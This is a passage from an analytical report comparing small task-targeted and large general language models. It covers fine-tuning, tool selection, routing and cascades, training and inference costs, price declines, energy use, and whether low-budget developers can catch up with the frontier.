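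The paper argues that small models are already capable enough, and lists some that match larger ones at following instructions, writing code and calling tools, which are outside programs such as a search engine or a booking system. However, many of the larger models were old. One small model matches 70-billion-parameter models from two years earlier, which shows that smaller models can now do what once took larger ones, but not that they are good enough for today's work. The paper also says that a 7-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 outperforms Claude 3.5 Sonnet. By DeepSeek's figures, it did so on competition mathematics but scored lower on graduate-level science, with 49.1% to Claude's 65.0%.

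Smaller task-targeted systems cost less to run. Belcak and colleagues say that a 7-billion-parameter model is 10 to 30 times cheaper to serve than one with 70 to 175 billion. That range roughly matches the ratio of parameter counts, so it applies to dense models, which use all their parameters for every token. Mistral Large 4, a mixture-of-experts model, uses only about seven times as many parameters per token as the 7-billion-parameter model. Belcak and colleagues also concede that a large provider can keep its chips busier than a company running its own specialized model, and that the question of cost is still open.

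Small task-targeted models are easier to retrain than large general models. Fine-tuning a small model takes a few GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip), so a developer can add or correct a behaviour overnight. Most users of large models, however, change behaviour by editing the prompt, which takes minutes, rather than by retraining.

The central premise is that agents use only a narrow part of what a model can do, but the evidence for it is thin. The researchers examined three open-source agents and estimated that small models could handle about 60%, 40% and 70% of their calls, but did not replace the calls and measure the results. Even if the estimates are right, small losses of reliability add up. If each call succeeds 97% of the time instead of 99%, the chance of 20 calls in a row succeeding falls from 82% to 54%.

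Agents need output in a strict format, because a program that expects a date in one form may crash if it gets another. This is a weak reason to prefer a small model. A model fine-tuned on a format will rarely stray from it, but software can also enforce the format by blocking any token that would break it. Sharma and Mehta recommend this method for small models, and it works for large ones too.

One agent can use several models, so a developer can reserve a large model for difficult calls. The developer then needs a reliable way to identify those calls.

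Each time an agent calls a large model, it produces a prompt and an answer that a developer can use to train a smaller replacement. The answers include the large model's mistakes, though, and some providers restrict the use of their models' output to train other models.

The main objection is that a large model will always beat a small one of the same generation, however narrow the task. Belcak and colleagues reply that scaling laws compare models with the same architecture and without fine-tuning. They add that a developer can tune the small model, let it reason for longer, and give it only simple pieces of a larger problem. But a fair comparison might also tune the large model, longer reasoning uses up part of the saving from using a small model, and some model or person has to break the problem into pieces.

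### Replacing a large model step by step

The paper also gives a procedure for moving an existing agent to small models. Suppose a shop has an agent that answers customers' emails with a large model. The shop would take these steps:

1. Log the agent's internal calls, including each prompt, answer and use of a tool.
2. Clean the data by removing customers' names, card numbers and other sensitive details. About 10,000 to 100,000 examples are enough for fine-tuning.
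3. Group similar calls automatically. One group might extract order numbers, and another might decide whether a message is a complaint.
4. Choose a small model for each group, based on its abilities, licence and memory needs.
5. Fine-tune each model on its group's examples, possibly by distillation from the large model.
6. Repeat the process as new data comes in and customers' requests change.

The list has no separate step for comparing the new model with the old one before the switch. Sharma and Mehta make this comparison by running the new model on a copy of live requests, where it cannot affect customers, and they return to the old one automatically if errors increase.

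They also propose judging systems by cost per successful task, which is total cost divided by the number of successes. A model that costs 1 cent per attempt and succeeds half the time costs 2 cents per success. But they count a call as successful if it has the right format and runs without an error, so a call that refunds $500 instead of $50 would count as a success.

### Choosing tools from a large collection

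Zhou, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *Training Small Language Models for Transferable Tool Selection*, tested one part of an agent's work directly. The researchers, from Meta and Carnegie Mellon University, trained models to choose the right tools from a collection of 1,419. The model works in three stages:

1. It splits a request such as "check the weather in Lisbon and convert $200 to euros" into separate steps.
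2. A keyword search finds up to 15 candidate tools for each step.
3. The model picks one tool for each step.

Three Qwen3 models were trained on about 20,000 requests, first with worked examples written by Meta's Llama-4-Maverick and then by reinforcement learning, with rewards based on the correct tools. The test had 2,124 new requests, and an answer counted as correct only if it contained exactly the right set of tools.

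| Model | Method | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion parameters | Trained | 37.6% |
| Qwen3, 4 billion | Trained | 40.3% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | Trained | 41.5% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | Untrained | 20.5% |
| Llama-4-Maverick, 402 billion | Best of four prompting methods | 30.6% |
| Llama-4-Maverick, 402 billion | Same three stages as the small models | 10.1% |

The training doubled the 8-billion-parameter model's score. The skill also carried over to other collections of tools, with the model beating Maverick on three of the four further benchmarks, in one case by 69.0% to 47.9%. Maverick won on the fourth, TaskBench, by 80.6% to 72.8%, a difference of eight requests out of 103.

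The comparison with Maverick is less impressive than the parameter counts suggest. Maverick is a mixture-of-experts model that uses 17 billion parameters per token, only about twice as many as the largest Qwen model. Meta released it in April 2025, so it was not a frontier model by October 2026. The researchers tested neither Claude nor ChatGPT, although they note that earlier work used one or the other for this task.

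The effort was also unequal, because the small models were trained on thousands of examples in the benchmark's own format, while Maverick was not fine-tuned and got only instructions and, in most cases, a few examples. Its score ranged from 8.6% to 30.6% depending on the prompting method, so a better method might have raised it further. The experiment shows that training a small model on this task beats prompting an older large one, but it does not separate the effects of size and training.

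Moore (2026), in *Journal Club*, adds that even the best model chose the wrong set of tools more often than the right one, and that the test did not check whether the chosen tools completed the user's task. The method also assumes that no step depends on the result of another. A request to find the cheapest flight and book a hotel for those dates would violate that assumption.

Some of the reported wins have been against stronger general models. Rosenblat mentions a 4-billion-parameter model that beat Claude Sonnet 4.5 on some search benchmarks, and another that beat the GPT-5 series in a few negotiations, such as bargaining over a salary. He does not give the scores or prompts, so it is hard to tell how much effort went into getting good results from the general models.

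### Finance and medicine

A better general model can quickly overtake a specialized one, as two comparisons from 2023 show. That March, Bloomberg announced BloombergGPT, a 50-billion-parameter model whose training text was about half financial documents. It beat general models of similar size on financial tasks. Later that year, Xianzhi Li, Samuel Chan and colleagues compared BloombergGPT with GPT-4 in *Are ChatGPT and GPT-4 General-Purpose Solvers for Financial Text Analytics?* On questions that required calculations from company reports, GPT-4 scored about 76% and BloombergGPT about 43%. GPT-4 was also much better at judging whether financial news was positive or negative.

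Specialization still helped on some tasks. BloombergGPT stayed slightly ahead of GPT-4 at picking out the names of people and companies, and a much smaller model fine-tuned to classify headlines beat both at that task. GPT-4 also probably used more than 100 times as much training compute as BloombergGPT. The comparison shows that specialized pretraining did not make up for a difference of that size, but it does not show that training on financial text was a poor use of a fixed amount of compute.

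In medicine, the leading specialist model was Med-PaLM 2, Google's fine-tuned version of a general model. It scored 86.5% on MedQA, a set of questions in the style of US medical licensing exams. *Can Generalist Foundation Models Outcompete Special-Purpose Tuning?* (Nori, Lee and colleagues, 2023) reports a score of 90.2% on the same test for GPT-4 without fine-tuning. For each question, a program found similar questions in the training set and put them in the prompt, along with reasoning GPT-4 had written for them. It then asked the question several times with the answer options in a different order each time and took the most common choice.

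With a simple prompt, GPT-4 scored about 82%, so it needed careful prompting to beat Med-PaLM 2. Those prompts used medical training questions, so the winning system was partly task-targeted too. A year later, Nori and colleagues reported that OpenAI's o1-preview scored 96% without any of these techniques.

In *Medical Adaptation of Large Language and Vision-Language Models*, Jeong, Garg and colleagues (2024) compared medical language models with the general models they were built from. They chose the best prompt for each model separately, which made the prompting effort more equal. The medical versions were better in 12% of comparisons, worse in 38% and not clearly different in the rest. This is stronger evidence than the comparison with GPT-4, because the two models in each pair had the same size and the same original training.

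More recent medical models have done better. Google said in 2025 that MedGemma, with 27 billion parameters, scored 87.7% on MedQA, within three points of DeepSeek-R1 at about a tenth of the inference cost. A specialist model can therefore come close to a much larger general model and be the better purchase for a hospital that needs many answers. MedQA is an exam, though, and tests only part of what a doctor does.

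### Following a company's procedures

Dennis, Patil and colleagues (2026) made this kind of comparison for customer service in *Compiling Agentic Workflows into LLM Weights*. They wrote flowcharts for booking travel, fixing problems with the video-call program Zoom, and handling insurance claims. They used Claude Sonnet 4.5 to generate thousands of conversations that followed the flowcharts, then fine-tuned small Qwen models on those conversations. They compared the small models with Claude Sonnet 4.5 itself, with the whole flowchart in its prompt.

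Each system handled 200 simulated customers per task. A judge scored the conversations from 1 to 5 on five criteria, including whether the agent completed the procedure and whether it used information accurately.

| Task | Fine-tuned model | Task success, fine-tuned | Task success, Claude | Accuracy, fine-tuned | Accuracy, Claude |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 3 billion parameters | 4.11 | 4.53 | 4.75 | 4.64 |
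| Zoom support | 8 billion | 4.50 | 4.92 | 4.26 | 4.92 |
| Insurance | 8 billion | 4.47 | 4.78 | 4.40 | 4.78 |

Claude did better than the 8-billion-parameter models on every criterion in all three tasks, except for accuracy in travel booking. Dennis and colleagues describe the small models as reaching 87–98% of Claude's quality. Those percentages make the gap look smaller than it is, because the lowest possible score is 1, not 0. On accuracy in Zoom support, the small model fell 0.74 short of a perfect score, about nine times as far as Claude, which fell 0.08 short. The small models failed to complete the procedure properly in 5.5% to 11% of conversations.

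The researchers estimate that the small models cost between 1/128 and 1/462 as much per conversation. At that price, a company might accept slightly worse help with a microphone, but not an error in an insurance settlement.

The same Claude model wrote the training conversations, played the customers and judged the results, which could have favoured either Claude or the small models. When GPT-4.1 rescored the conversations, the small models reached 83–99% of Claude's quality, so the choice of judge made little difference. The customers were simulated, and real ones may be harder to predict. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was also no longer Anthropic's best model when the paper appeared in May 2026, so the small models were probably further behind the frontier than these results suggest.

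The experiment also compared the small models with a program that led Claude through the flowchart one step at a time. The small models matched or beat the program on most criteria in insurance, where the program failed in 17% of conversations and the small model in 9%. Putting the whole procedure in the prompt was simpler and worked better than using the program, so a comparison with the program alone would have made fine-tuning look better than it was.

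In *Rethinking Scale*, Wang (2026) tested models below 10 billion parameters alone, as single agents with tools, and in groups of cooperating agents. Single agents with tools gave the best balance of performance and cost, while groups added cost for limited gains.

### Routing and cascades

A developer can use different models for different requests. A router predicts how hard a request is and picks a model before any model attempts it. A cascade tries a small model first and passes the request to a larger one if the attempt fails.

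Zhou, Sviridov and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Inference Cost of Coding Agents with Timeout Cascades*, provide a worked example from software repair. They used two open-weight models, GLM-4.7-Flash with 30 billion parameters and GLM-4.7 with 355 billion, on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 real programming problems. The small model was useful mainly on the easier problems:

| Time an experienced engineer would need | Small model | Large model |
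|---|---|---|
| Less than 15 minutes | 62% | 77% |
| 15 minutes to 1 hour | 36% | 68% |
| More than 1 hour | 2% | 36% |

The researchers then used the recorded attempts on 466 of the problems to calculate the cost of different policies. If the small model failed, the large model started the problem from the beginning.

| Policy | GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| Large model for every problem | 2,585 |
| Cascade: small model first, then large if needed | 2,160 |
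| Router that always judges difficulty correctly | 2,122 |
| Router that always judges difficulty wrongly | 2,623 |

The cascade saved 16% of GPU-hours. A perfect router, which sent the 38 hardest problems straight to the large model, saved only 38 GPU-hours more, so each wasted attempt by the small model used about one GPU-hour. Sending an easy problem to the large model wasted slightly more, about 1.4 GPU-hours.

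If a small attempt uses s GPU-hours, a large one uses L, and the small model succeeds with probability p, the cascade uses s + (1 − p)L on average. It saves compute compared with running the large model alone whenever p is greater than s/L. Since s is about 1 and L about 5.5, the small model has to solve more than about 18% of the problems. It does so easily on the two easier groups but not on the hardest one.

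Misrouting also adds time. The large model took 42 minutes per problem on average, while the cheapest version of the cascade took 85. The delay may not matter for work a programmer leaves running overnight, but it would be a serious drawback for someone waiting at a screen.

The table omits what may be the cascade's largest drawback, which is that it can accept wrong answers from the small model. These calculations used the benchmark's own tests to check the small model's answers, so the cascade never accepted a wrong one. It therefore could not do worse than the large model, and it solved 73.4% of the problems compared with the large model's 71.2%. A programmer fixing a new bug usually has no complete set of tests. If a weaker check wrongly accepted one in ten of the small model's failures, the saving would remain, but the cascade's success rate would fall to about 70%, below that of the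 large model alone.

Routers lack even this feedback, and in practice they have performed poorly. *Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (2026) reports that a capable router can beat the best single model, because different models fail on different questions. However, it is difficult to predict which model will fail. *LLMRouterBench* (2026) compared routing methods across 33 models and 21 datasets. Most of the methods performed about equally well, and several recent ones, including commercial routers, did not reliably beat a simple baseline.

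Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Routing Plateau*, found the same pattern among 21 methods, all of which fell well short of choosing the best model for each question. They suggest that routers mostly learn which models are good on average and learn little about individual questions. Training on 300,000 questions and using larger networks raised the accuracy of eight routers by only 1.24 percentage points on average.

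*Dynamic LLM Routers are Often Misguided* (2026) found that routers send too few hard questions to the stronger model, and that some commercial routers favour that model for questions with short answers, which tend to be easier. Correcting these faults did not help much. With the models tested, a router that sent hard questions to the stronger model was no more accurate than one that chose at random and spent the same amount. When a developer has already picked a few good models at different prices, a router may add little.

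### When each approach works better

Specialized systems are better suited to stable tasks. Dennis and colleagues needed 30 to 50 minutes to retrain a model after a change to its procedure, which is fast enough for a refund policy that changes every few months. Retraining is a poor way to update prices that change every hour, which belong in a database or a prompt. A general model is more useful while a company is still working out what it needs. Rosenblat credits this point to Raffi Krikorian of Mozilla, who suggests starting with the most capable model available and narrowing the system later.

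Checkable output matters for both training and use. A weather service can compare each forecast with the next day's weather, and AlphaFold's developers could compare its predictions with laboratory measurements. Without such a check, a developer has trouble creating good training examples, and a cascade has no reliable signal for when to call the larger model.

High volume favours specialization because the cost of building the system is spread over more requests, although the break-even point depends on prices and on how busy the chips are. Private data can favour it too, since a hospital that runs its own model does not have to send patients' records to another company. Privacy alone does not require a narrow model, though, because open-weight general models with 20 to 30 billion parameters can run on a single consumer graphics card, as Rosenblat points out.

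General models do better when requests are new or varied. A fine-tuned model learns from past cases, so it may handle ordinary insurance claims well but fail on one involving a new kind of accident. Sharma and Mehta, who favour small models, still recommend large ones for questions that need broad knowledge, safety-critical decisions in unfamiliar conditions, and repairs across large collections of code.

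General models also have an advantage on tasks with many steps. *AgenticQwen* (2026) describes small models that perform well at reasoning and using tools in industrial systems. It also reports that open-ended work remains difficult for these models, and that deep searches can require more text than its versions with 8 billion and 30 billion parameters can take in at once.

When a job combines both kinds of work, the general model can call the specialized one as a tool. A language model that writes chess lessons can use Stockfish to find the best move and then explain it in words, which Stockfish cannot do.

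## What each path costs to build and run

A specialized model can cost less per answer and still be the more expensive choice. The result depends on which of four costs the comparison includes:

- Research covers salaries, data, experiments and training runs that fail.
- The final training run produces the model that the developer releases.
- Running the model takes compute for every answer.
- Mistakes take time and money to find and correct, and the user usually pays for them.

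### What a published training cost covers

Published training costs usually cover only the final run. The best-known example is the $5.576 million in DeepSeek's report on DeepSeek-V3, which covers 2.788 million chip-hours at an assumed rent of $2 per hour. Pretraining took 2.664 million of those hours, which is plausible because it implies that each chip performed about 3.4 × 10¹⁴ operations per second, roughly a third of its top speed.

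DeepSeek said that the total excludes its earlier research and experiments. It also excludes salaries and data. SemiAnalysis, a chip-industry research firm, estimated that DeepSeek's servers cost about $1.6 billion, though the company could use them for many projects. DeepSeek later put the cost of turning V3 into R1 at $294,000, excluding the cost of V3 itself.

Investors sold technology stocks in January 2025 after reports that DeepSeek had developed a model for a few million dollars, according to *Insiders say the future of AI will be smaller and cheaper* (Edwards, 2025). *When will language models be good enough?* cites leaked documents suggesting that OpenAI's training costs are roughly $10 billion (Raffel, 2026). The second figure is about 1,800 times the first, but the ratio doesn't measure efficiency because DeepSeek's figure is for one run, while OpenAI's seems to be a company-wide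 total.

The cost of the final training run is the easiest to count, and outsiders can estimate it from a model's parameters and training tokens. Research costs are harder to assign to a single model, because a failed experiment may guide several later ones. Research can also cost more than the final run. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI spent about $5 billion on compute for research and training in 2024, mostly on experiments and unreleased models.

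The final training run for a task-targeted system can cost very little. At $2 per chip-hour, 100 chip-hours of fine-tuning cost $200. Most of the money goes to the people who collect examples, test the model and connect it to other software.

### When a specialized model pays for itself

A specialized model that costs F to build and saves s per call compared with a general model pays for itself after F/s calls.

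CloudZero, a cloud-spending tracker, lists Claude Opus 5.5 at $4 per million input tokens and $20 per million output tokens. A call with 1,000 input tokens and 200 output tokens therefore costs $0.008, split evenly between input and output. Suppose a company spends $50,000 on a specialized model that costs $0.0008 per call. It saves $0.0072 per call and breaks even after about 6.9 million calls, which takes almost two years at 10,000 calls a day or about a week at a million a day.

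The fair comparison is with the cheapest general option that does the job. Anthropic charges half price for batch jobs, which suit work that can wait. If the company could use that discount, the specialized model would save only $0.0032 per call and would need 15.6 million calls to break even.

The cost of running agents has to be calculated differently because they resend much of the same text at every step, and providers store this text and charge less for it. In *Can your AI agent be cheaper?* (2026), this cached input made up about 90% of the tokens in a set of coding tasks. Output made up less than 4% of the tokens but about half the cost. At Opus 5.5's prices, with cached input at $0.20 per million tokens, a million tokens in those proportions would cost about $1.16. Without the caching discount, they would cost $4.58, so a company that ignores caching could greatly overestimate what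 a specialized model would save.

A small difference in error rates can matter more than any of these prices. If the specialized model makes one more error per hundred calls than the general model, and each error costs $1, the extra errors cost $0.01 per call, which is more than the general model's whole price. If e is the extra error rate and c is the cost of an error, the specialized model is cheaper to run only when the saving per call, s, is greater than e × c. With a saving of $0.0072, it breaks even at one extra $1 error in every 139 calls, or one extra $50 error in about every 6,900. If it makes fewer errors than the general model, it can be worth buying even at a higher price per call.

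Rare errors are also easy to miss. *Bigger AI models aren't always better* (Mills, 2026) describes an online shop that resolved most of its customer-service chats. Conviva, which sells software for analysing such chats, examined more than 75,000 conversations from one week and found that some customers had received larger refunds than they had agreed to, such as 25% instead of 20%. This happened in under 1% of chats but amounted to more than 10,000 overpaid refunds a year.

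Having a person check every answer is expensive too. At $30 an hour, a one-minute check costs $0.50, more than 60 times the price of the call to Opus 5.5.

### How fast the price of a fixed ability falls

The saving from a specialized model shrinks if general models of the same ability become cheaper. Researchers have measured this fall in price in several ways. In 2025, Epoch AI tracked the price per token of models that reach a given benchmark score. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) also counted the tokens each model used, to get the price of a whole benchmark run. *The plunging price of thought* (Roodman, 2026) looked for the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks, using any model and any amount of reasoning. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) built a price index for the wider market.

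| Study | Price measured | Yearly fall for a fixed ability |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Per token | 9-fold to 900-fold, with a median of 50-fold |
| Gundlach and colleagues | Per benchmark run | 5-fold to 10-fold |
| Roodman | Cheapest route to a benchmark score | 13-fold |
| Zhu | Per token, across the market | 1.7-fold, or about 40% |
| Zhu | Per completed task | No fall established |

Gundlach and colleagues give token use as one reason their estimate is lower than Epoch AI's. If a new model costs a tenth as much per token but writes five times as many tokens, the price of an answer only halves. Their study also covers a later period, from April 2024 to November 2025, so it may have missed unusually fast price falls when the technology was new.

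How fast prices fall also depends on the level of ability. On the science test GPQA Diamond, Gundlach and colleagues found that prices fell 31-fold a year for the highest-scoring group of models and 1.7-fold for the lowest. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* reports a similar pattern in Roodman's study. The cost of a new ability fell by about 66% a quarter at first (equivalent to 75-fold a year) and by 32% a quarter after two years (less than 5-fold a year). One possible reason is that companies can charge extra for a new ability until competitors catch up.

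Roodman and Bye (2026) give an extreme example of falling costs in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*. They estimate that in January 2025 a model in OpenAI's o3 series could score 75% on GPQA Diamond for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for about 0.04 cents a question.

Zhu's index falls more slowly partly because it covers prices across the market, while Roodman tracks the cheapest way to reach each score. Zhu first tracked the posted prices of individual models, as statistical agencies often do, and found that they fell only 7% a year. This method misses most improvements because they arrive in new models. For example, according to CloudZero, Anthropic charged $5 and $25 per million tokens for every Opus model it released in 2026 before Opus 5.5, though the models improved.

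To allow for such improvements, Zhu estimated each model's ability from its benchmark scores and fitted this equation:

log(price) = constant + β × ability + month effect

Here β measures how much prices rise with model capability, and changes in the month effect show how prices move when capability stays the same. The central estimates of the price decline range from 29% to 59% per year, depending on how Zhu handled measurement error and whether the scale included six benchmarks that may have leaked into training data. Half of the decline in the main estimate came in two months of 2025, when models such as DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-5 nano entered the data. The index did not fall from January to July 2026.

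The first version of the paper, from August 2026, also reported a result for the price per completed task, but Zhu withdrew it in the November revision. The token counts came from a single measurement that summer, and Zhu had applied them to earlier months. The data also covered only 14 of the 87 models that set the lowest costs in Roodman's study, so Zhu could not use them to test the 13-fold estimate.

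Falling prices only partly reflect technical progress. Gundlach and colleagues found that prices for open-weight models on GPQA Diamond fell 4.6-fold a year. Hardware became about 1.4 times cheaper for the same performance, which leaves roughly a 3-fold gain from better methods. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) adds that distillation and longer training also lower running costs, and cites an estimate that cutting inference compute 10-fold takes 10 to 100 times as much training compute. Gundlach and colleagues count distillation as a better method, so part of their 3-fold gain may depend on extra training.

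These rates can change the break-even calculation. Suppose the price of a general model as good as Opus 5.5 falls by 47% every quarter, the average in Roodman's study, while the specialized model still costs $0.0008 per call. The general model becomes cheaper after a year, so the company needs about 44,000 calls a day to recover its $50,000 before then. If the price falls by 40% a year instead, the specialized model stays cheaper for more than four years and needs only about 12,000 calls a day. The company could also switch to a newer small model, but would have to pay part of the building cost again.

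### Why the best models can cost more to run

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that the cost of running the best available model on a benchmark rose 3-fold to 18-fold a year, even as the cost of reaching a given level of performance fell. For example, if the same amount of inference costs a tenth as much but the next improvement needs 100 times as much inference, the total cost rises 10-fold. The estimate relies on only five to seven record-setting models per benchmark, so the exact rate is uncertain.

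*Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (Du, 2026) found a similar divide in prices per token. Prices halved every 1.1 years for economy models but showed almost no trend for flagship models, largely because reasoning models cost so much more.

Redwood Research argues that the cost per task has risen because models complete longer tasks, but that it has not risen relative to the cost of human labour. It estimates that frontier models complete tasks at their 50% time horizon for about 3% of what a person would cost. If that figure covers a single attempt, a buyer who needs two attempts per success would pay about 6%, plus the cost of checking which attempt worked. A high bill may still be good value for a long task, but it would be wasteful for sorting invoices.

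### Energy per task and in total

Energy use per task can fall while total energy use rises. Google reported in August 2025 that the median text prompt to its Gemini assistant used 0.24 watt-hours, 33 times less than a year earlier. The median is a poor guide to the heaviest uses, because an agent that works for an hour may process thousands of times as much text as a short answer requires.

Training also uses energy, which developers can spread over later use. Researchers at Google and the University of California, Berkeley, estimated that training GPT-3 took 1,287 megawatt-hours, or about as much as 5.4 billion prompts at Google's figure for energy per prompt. As with money, an estimate for one training run leaves out experiments and failed runs. Repeating a task after a wrong answer also uses more energy.

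The International Energy Agency (IEA) estimated in *Energy and AI* (2025) that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, or 1.5% of the world total. It projected about 945 terawatt-hours by 2030. These figures include ordinary computing as well as AI. The IEA expected electricity use by servers with specialized chips, mainly for AI, to grow by 30% a year, compared with 9% for conventional servers.

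A lower price does not necessarily mean an equal saving in energy. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* puts the cost of a typical one-gigawatt data centre at $38 billion up front and $0.9 billion a year to operate. Spread over ten years, the up-front cost is still more than four times the annual operating cost. Cheaper chips or lower profit margins can therefore cut the price of an answer without saving any electricity. At full power, the data centre would use about 8.8 terawatt-hours a year, around 2% of what all data centres used in 2024.

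A small model generally uses less energy per token, but it may lose some of that advantage on a company's own server if the server is idle most of the day.

### Whether cheaper AI increases total use

In 1865, the economist William Stanley Jevons argued that more efficient steam engines would increase Britain's use of coal, because cheaper power would create new uses for it. Economists call this the Jevons paradox. Whether it applies to AI depends on how strongly demand responds to lower prices. If the price falls 10-fold, total spending doubles if use grows 20-fold but halves if use grows only 5-fold. The same calculation gives the change in total energy use when energy per task falls.

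Wing's *Who Makes Money When Inference Gets 10x Cheaper?*, an article from a venture capital firm, supports the idea that demand will keep up as prices fall. According to the article, the price of a fixed ability fell roughly 10-fold a year for four years, yet the businesses supplying AI still reported record revenue in 2026. This does not prove that lower prices caused the revenue growth, because models also became more capable.

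Gabriel Snyder of Newsweek, whose argument Mills summarizes, accepts that demand may keep growing but doubts this will protect companies that sell computing power, since profits could move to the companies that use AI. Snyder also points out that Jevons worried about how long Britain's advantage would last once its cheap energy became more expensive and competitors caught up. The two sides therefore disagree more about who will profit than about whether use will grow.

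The effect of efficiency on total compute probably varies by task. A company will not receive more invoices just because sorting them gets cheaper, so a more efficient invoice-sorter should reduce the compute it uses. But a programmer who can run a coding agent for a tenth of the price may run twenty instead of one, and so use more compute overall.

### Whether buyers will settle for "good enough"

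Raffel compares language models to passenger aircraft. In the 1960s, after years of planes getting faster, Boeing treated the 747 as less important than its planned supersonic airliner. Supersonic flight proved too expensive and noisy, and about sixty years later most airliners still resemble the 747. Raffel suggests that larger language models may also stop being worth their cost. Someone who wants a taco recipe gains little from a model that can solve open problems in mathematics. Raffel cites an Epoch AI estimate that training costs rise about 5-fold a year, although Hindustan Times reports 3.5-fold.

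Extra ability can be wasteful. Raffel describes Anthropic's Fable model building its own testing software to fix a bug that needed two lines of code. He thinks a weaker model with suitable tools would have done the job better, and recommends putting more effort into shrinking models that are already good enough. Babak Hodjat, chief AI officer at the technology company Cognizant, similarly told Edwards that a model does not need to be bigger once it can follow instructions in a limited field, use tools and communicate with other agents.

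The comparison with aircraft has limits. A faster plane makes the same journey in less time, but a more capable model may complete work that earlier models could not do. Supersonic flight stayed expensive, whereas the price of a new AI ability has tended to fall quickly. Buyers of distilled models still depend on someone paying to develop frontier models.

Some companies have already moved to cheaper models. *Do smaller AI models threaten the big technology companies?*, a Financial Times column (Burn-Murdoch and O'Connor, 2026), reports that Harvey, which makes AI tools for lawyers, fine-tuned an open-weight Kimi model and matched frontier models at one eleventh of the cost. But days before the results appeared, Anthropic had released a new Opus model that outperformed Harvey's.

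The investment firm Bridgewater trained a Qwen model on its investors' judgments. The model reached 85% accuracy and made about 30% fewer errors than frontier models, at one fourteenth of the cost. Burn-Murdoch and O'Connor think this advantage may last longer because outside developers cannot obtain the private knowledge behind it.

Frontier laboratories also sell cheap models. Tabarrok (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, argues that open-weight models are less of a threat to them because they keep lowering the price of any given ability. In November 2025, however, Gundlach and colleagues found that open-weight models offered most of the best choices on GPQA Diamond at low and medium cost, while closed models led mainly at the highest scores. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Stop Competing on Smarts and Start Competing on Price* reports that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all cut or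 froze their prices within six weeks in the summer of 2026.

Revenue suggests that buyers still want the laboratories' products. Edwards put OpenAI's revenue at $20 billion in late 2025, and Axios reported in September 2026 that its annual recurring revenue was near $70 billion. Reuters reported that Anthropic's annualized revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Both 2026 figures came from unnamed sources. They also combine sales of large and small models, so they do not show how many customers pay for the most capable ones.

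A laboratory with strong sales may still fail to recover the cost of its next model. Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* notes that customers have little reason to stay with one provider if a better and cheaper service may appear within months. A laboratory may therefore have only a short time to charge a high price for a new ability.

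## Who can build capable models and who depends on them

How long a laboratory can stay ahead affects both the prices it can charge and who can build capable models. If developers with small budgets can catch up, many organizations will be able to build such models. Otherwise, everyone else will depend on a few suppliers.

### The argument that small budgets catch up

Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue in *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth* that diminishing returns to compute will eventually bring models trained on small budgets close to the best ones. They compare two developers who start with the same budget, $1,000 in their main example. One spends the same amount every year and trains what they call "meek" models. The other, a frontier developer, increases its spending every year. Both benefit from cheaper hardware and better methods, so even the fixed budget buys more effective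 compute each year.

Suppose effective compute grows 3-fold a year for the fixed-budget developer and 12-fold a year for the frontier developer. If reducible loss falls as a power law with exponent α, the gap between them after t years is:

Gap = R × (3^(−αt) − 12^(−αt))

R is the reducible loss that both start with. The table gives losses as a percentage of R and uses an exponent of 0.154, which comes from the original Chinchilla constants.

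| Years | Frontier developer's compute advantage | Loss left, fixed budget | Loss left, frontier | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 100% | 100% | 0 |
| 2 | 16-fold | 71% | 47% | 25 points |
| 4 | 256-fold | 51% | 22% | 29 points |
| 10 | 1 million-fold | 18% | 2% | 16 points |
| 20 | 1 trillion-fold | 3.4% | 0.05% | 3.3 points |

The gap peaks after ln(ln 12 / ln 3) / (α × ln 4) years, or about 3.8 years. By then the frontier developer has removed most of its reducible loss, so more compute helps it little, while the fixed-budget developer still has a lot left to remove.

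The result does not depend on the frontier developer increasing its compute 12-fold a year for 20 years, which no company could do. The gap hardly changed when Gundlach and colleagues let the developer's investment slow or stop growing after five years. The exponent matters more, and when they used 0.057, a value from Kaplan's earlier work, the gap peaked at about ten years.

The starting point is the year when the fixed budget would have paid for the best model in the world. That was about 2017 for $1,000 and 2019 for the $25,000 to $50,000 that GPT-2 reportedly cost. The frontier's advantage over a developer with GPT-2's budget should therefore have peaked in the early or middle 2020s.

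People who only want to use a model catch up faster. Gundlach and colleagues assume that running costs fall 9-fold a year, the slowest of Epoch AI's estimates. Each year, a user with a fixed budget per answer can then run a model nine times as large, which under the Chinchilla rule takes 81 times as much compute to train. Someone else still has to train that model and make it available, so this version of the argument is about wider access to capable models and has little bearing on who can build them.

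A small gap in loss between two models can be very hard to notice. Gundlach and colleagues calculate how much ordinary text an ideal observer would need to tell which model predicts it better. For a 5% chance of error, the observer needs about 2.65 tokens divided by the gap in nats, so a gap of 0.1 takes about 27 tokens to detect and a gap of 0.001 takes about 2,650. Specialized text would reveal the difference sooner, so two models that seem identical in everyday conversation may still differ in a subject like organic chemistry.

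The evidence from real models is mixed. Among commercial models priced between $0.50 and $1 per million tokens, the best score on MMLU-Pro moved closer to the best score overall. Among open models compared by parameter count, a rough substitute for training compute, the gap was steady or growing.

### Why the measure decides the answer

Fogelson and colleagues, a group that includes all three researchers behind the original argument, revised it in 2026. They proved that the outcome depends on how people measure performance:

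- If the measure has an upper limit, such as 100% on a test, the gap eventually closes.
- If it has no upper limit, the gap closes only if the measure grows more slowly than log log C, where C is effective compute. This result assumes that the measure grows in a fairly regular way.

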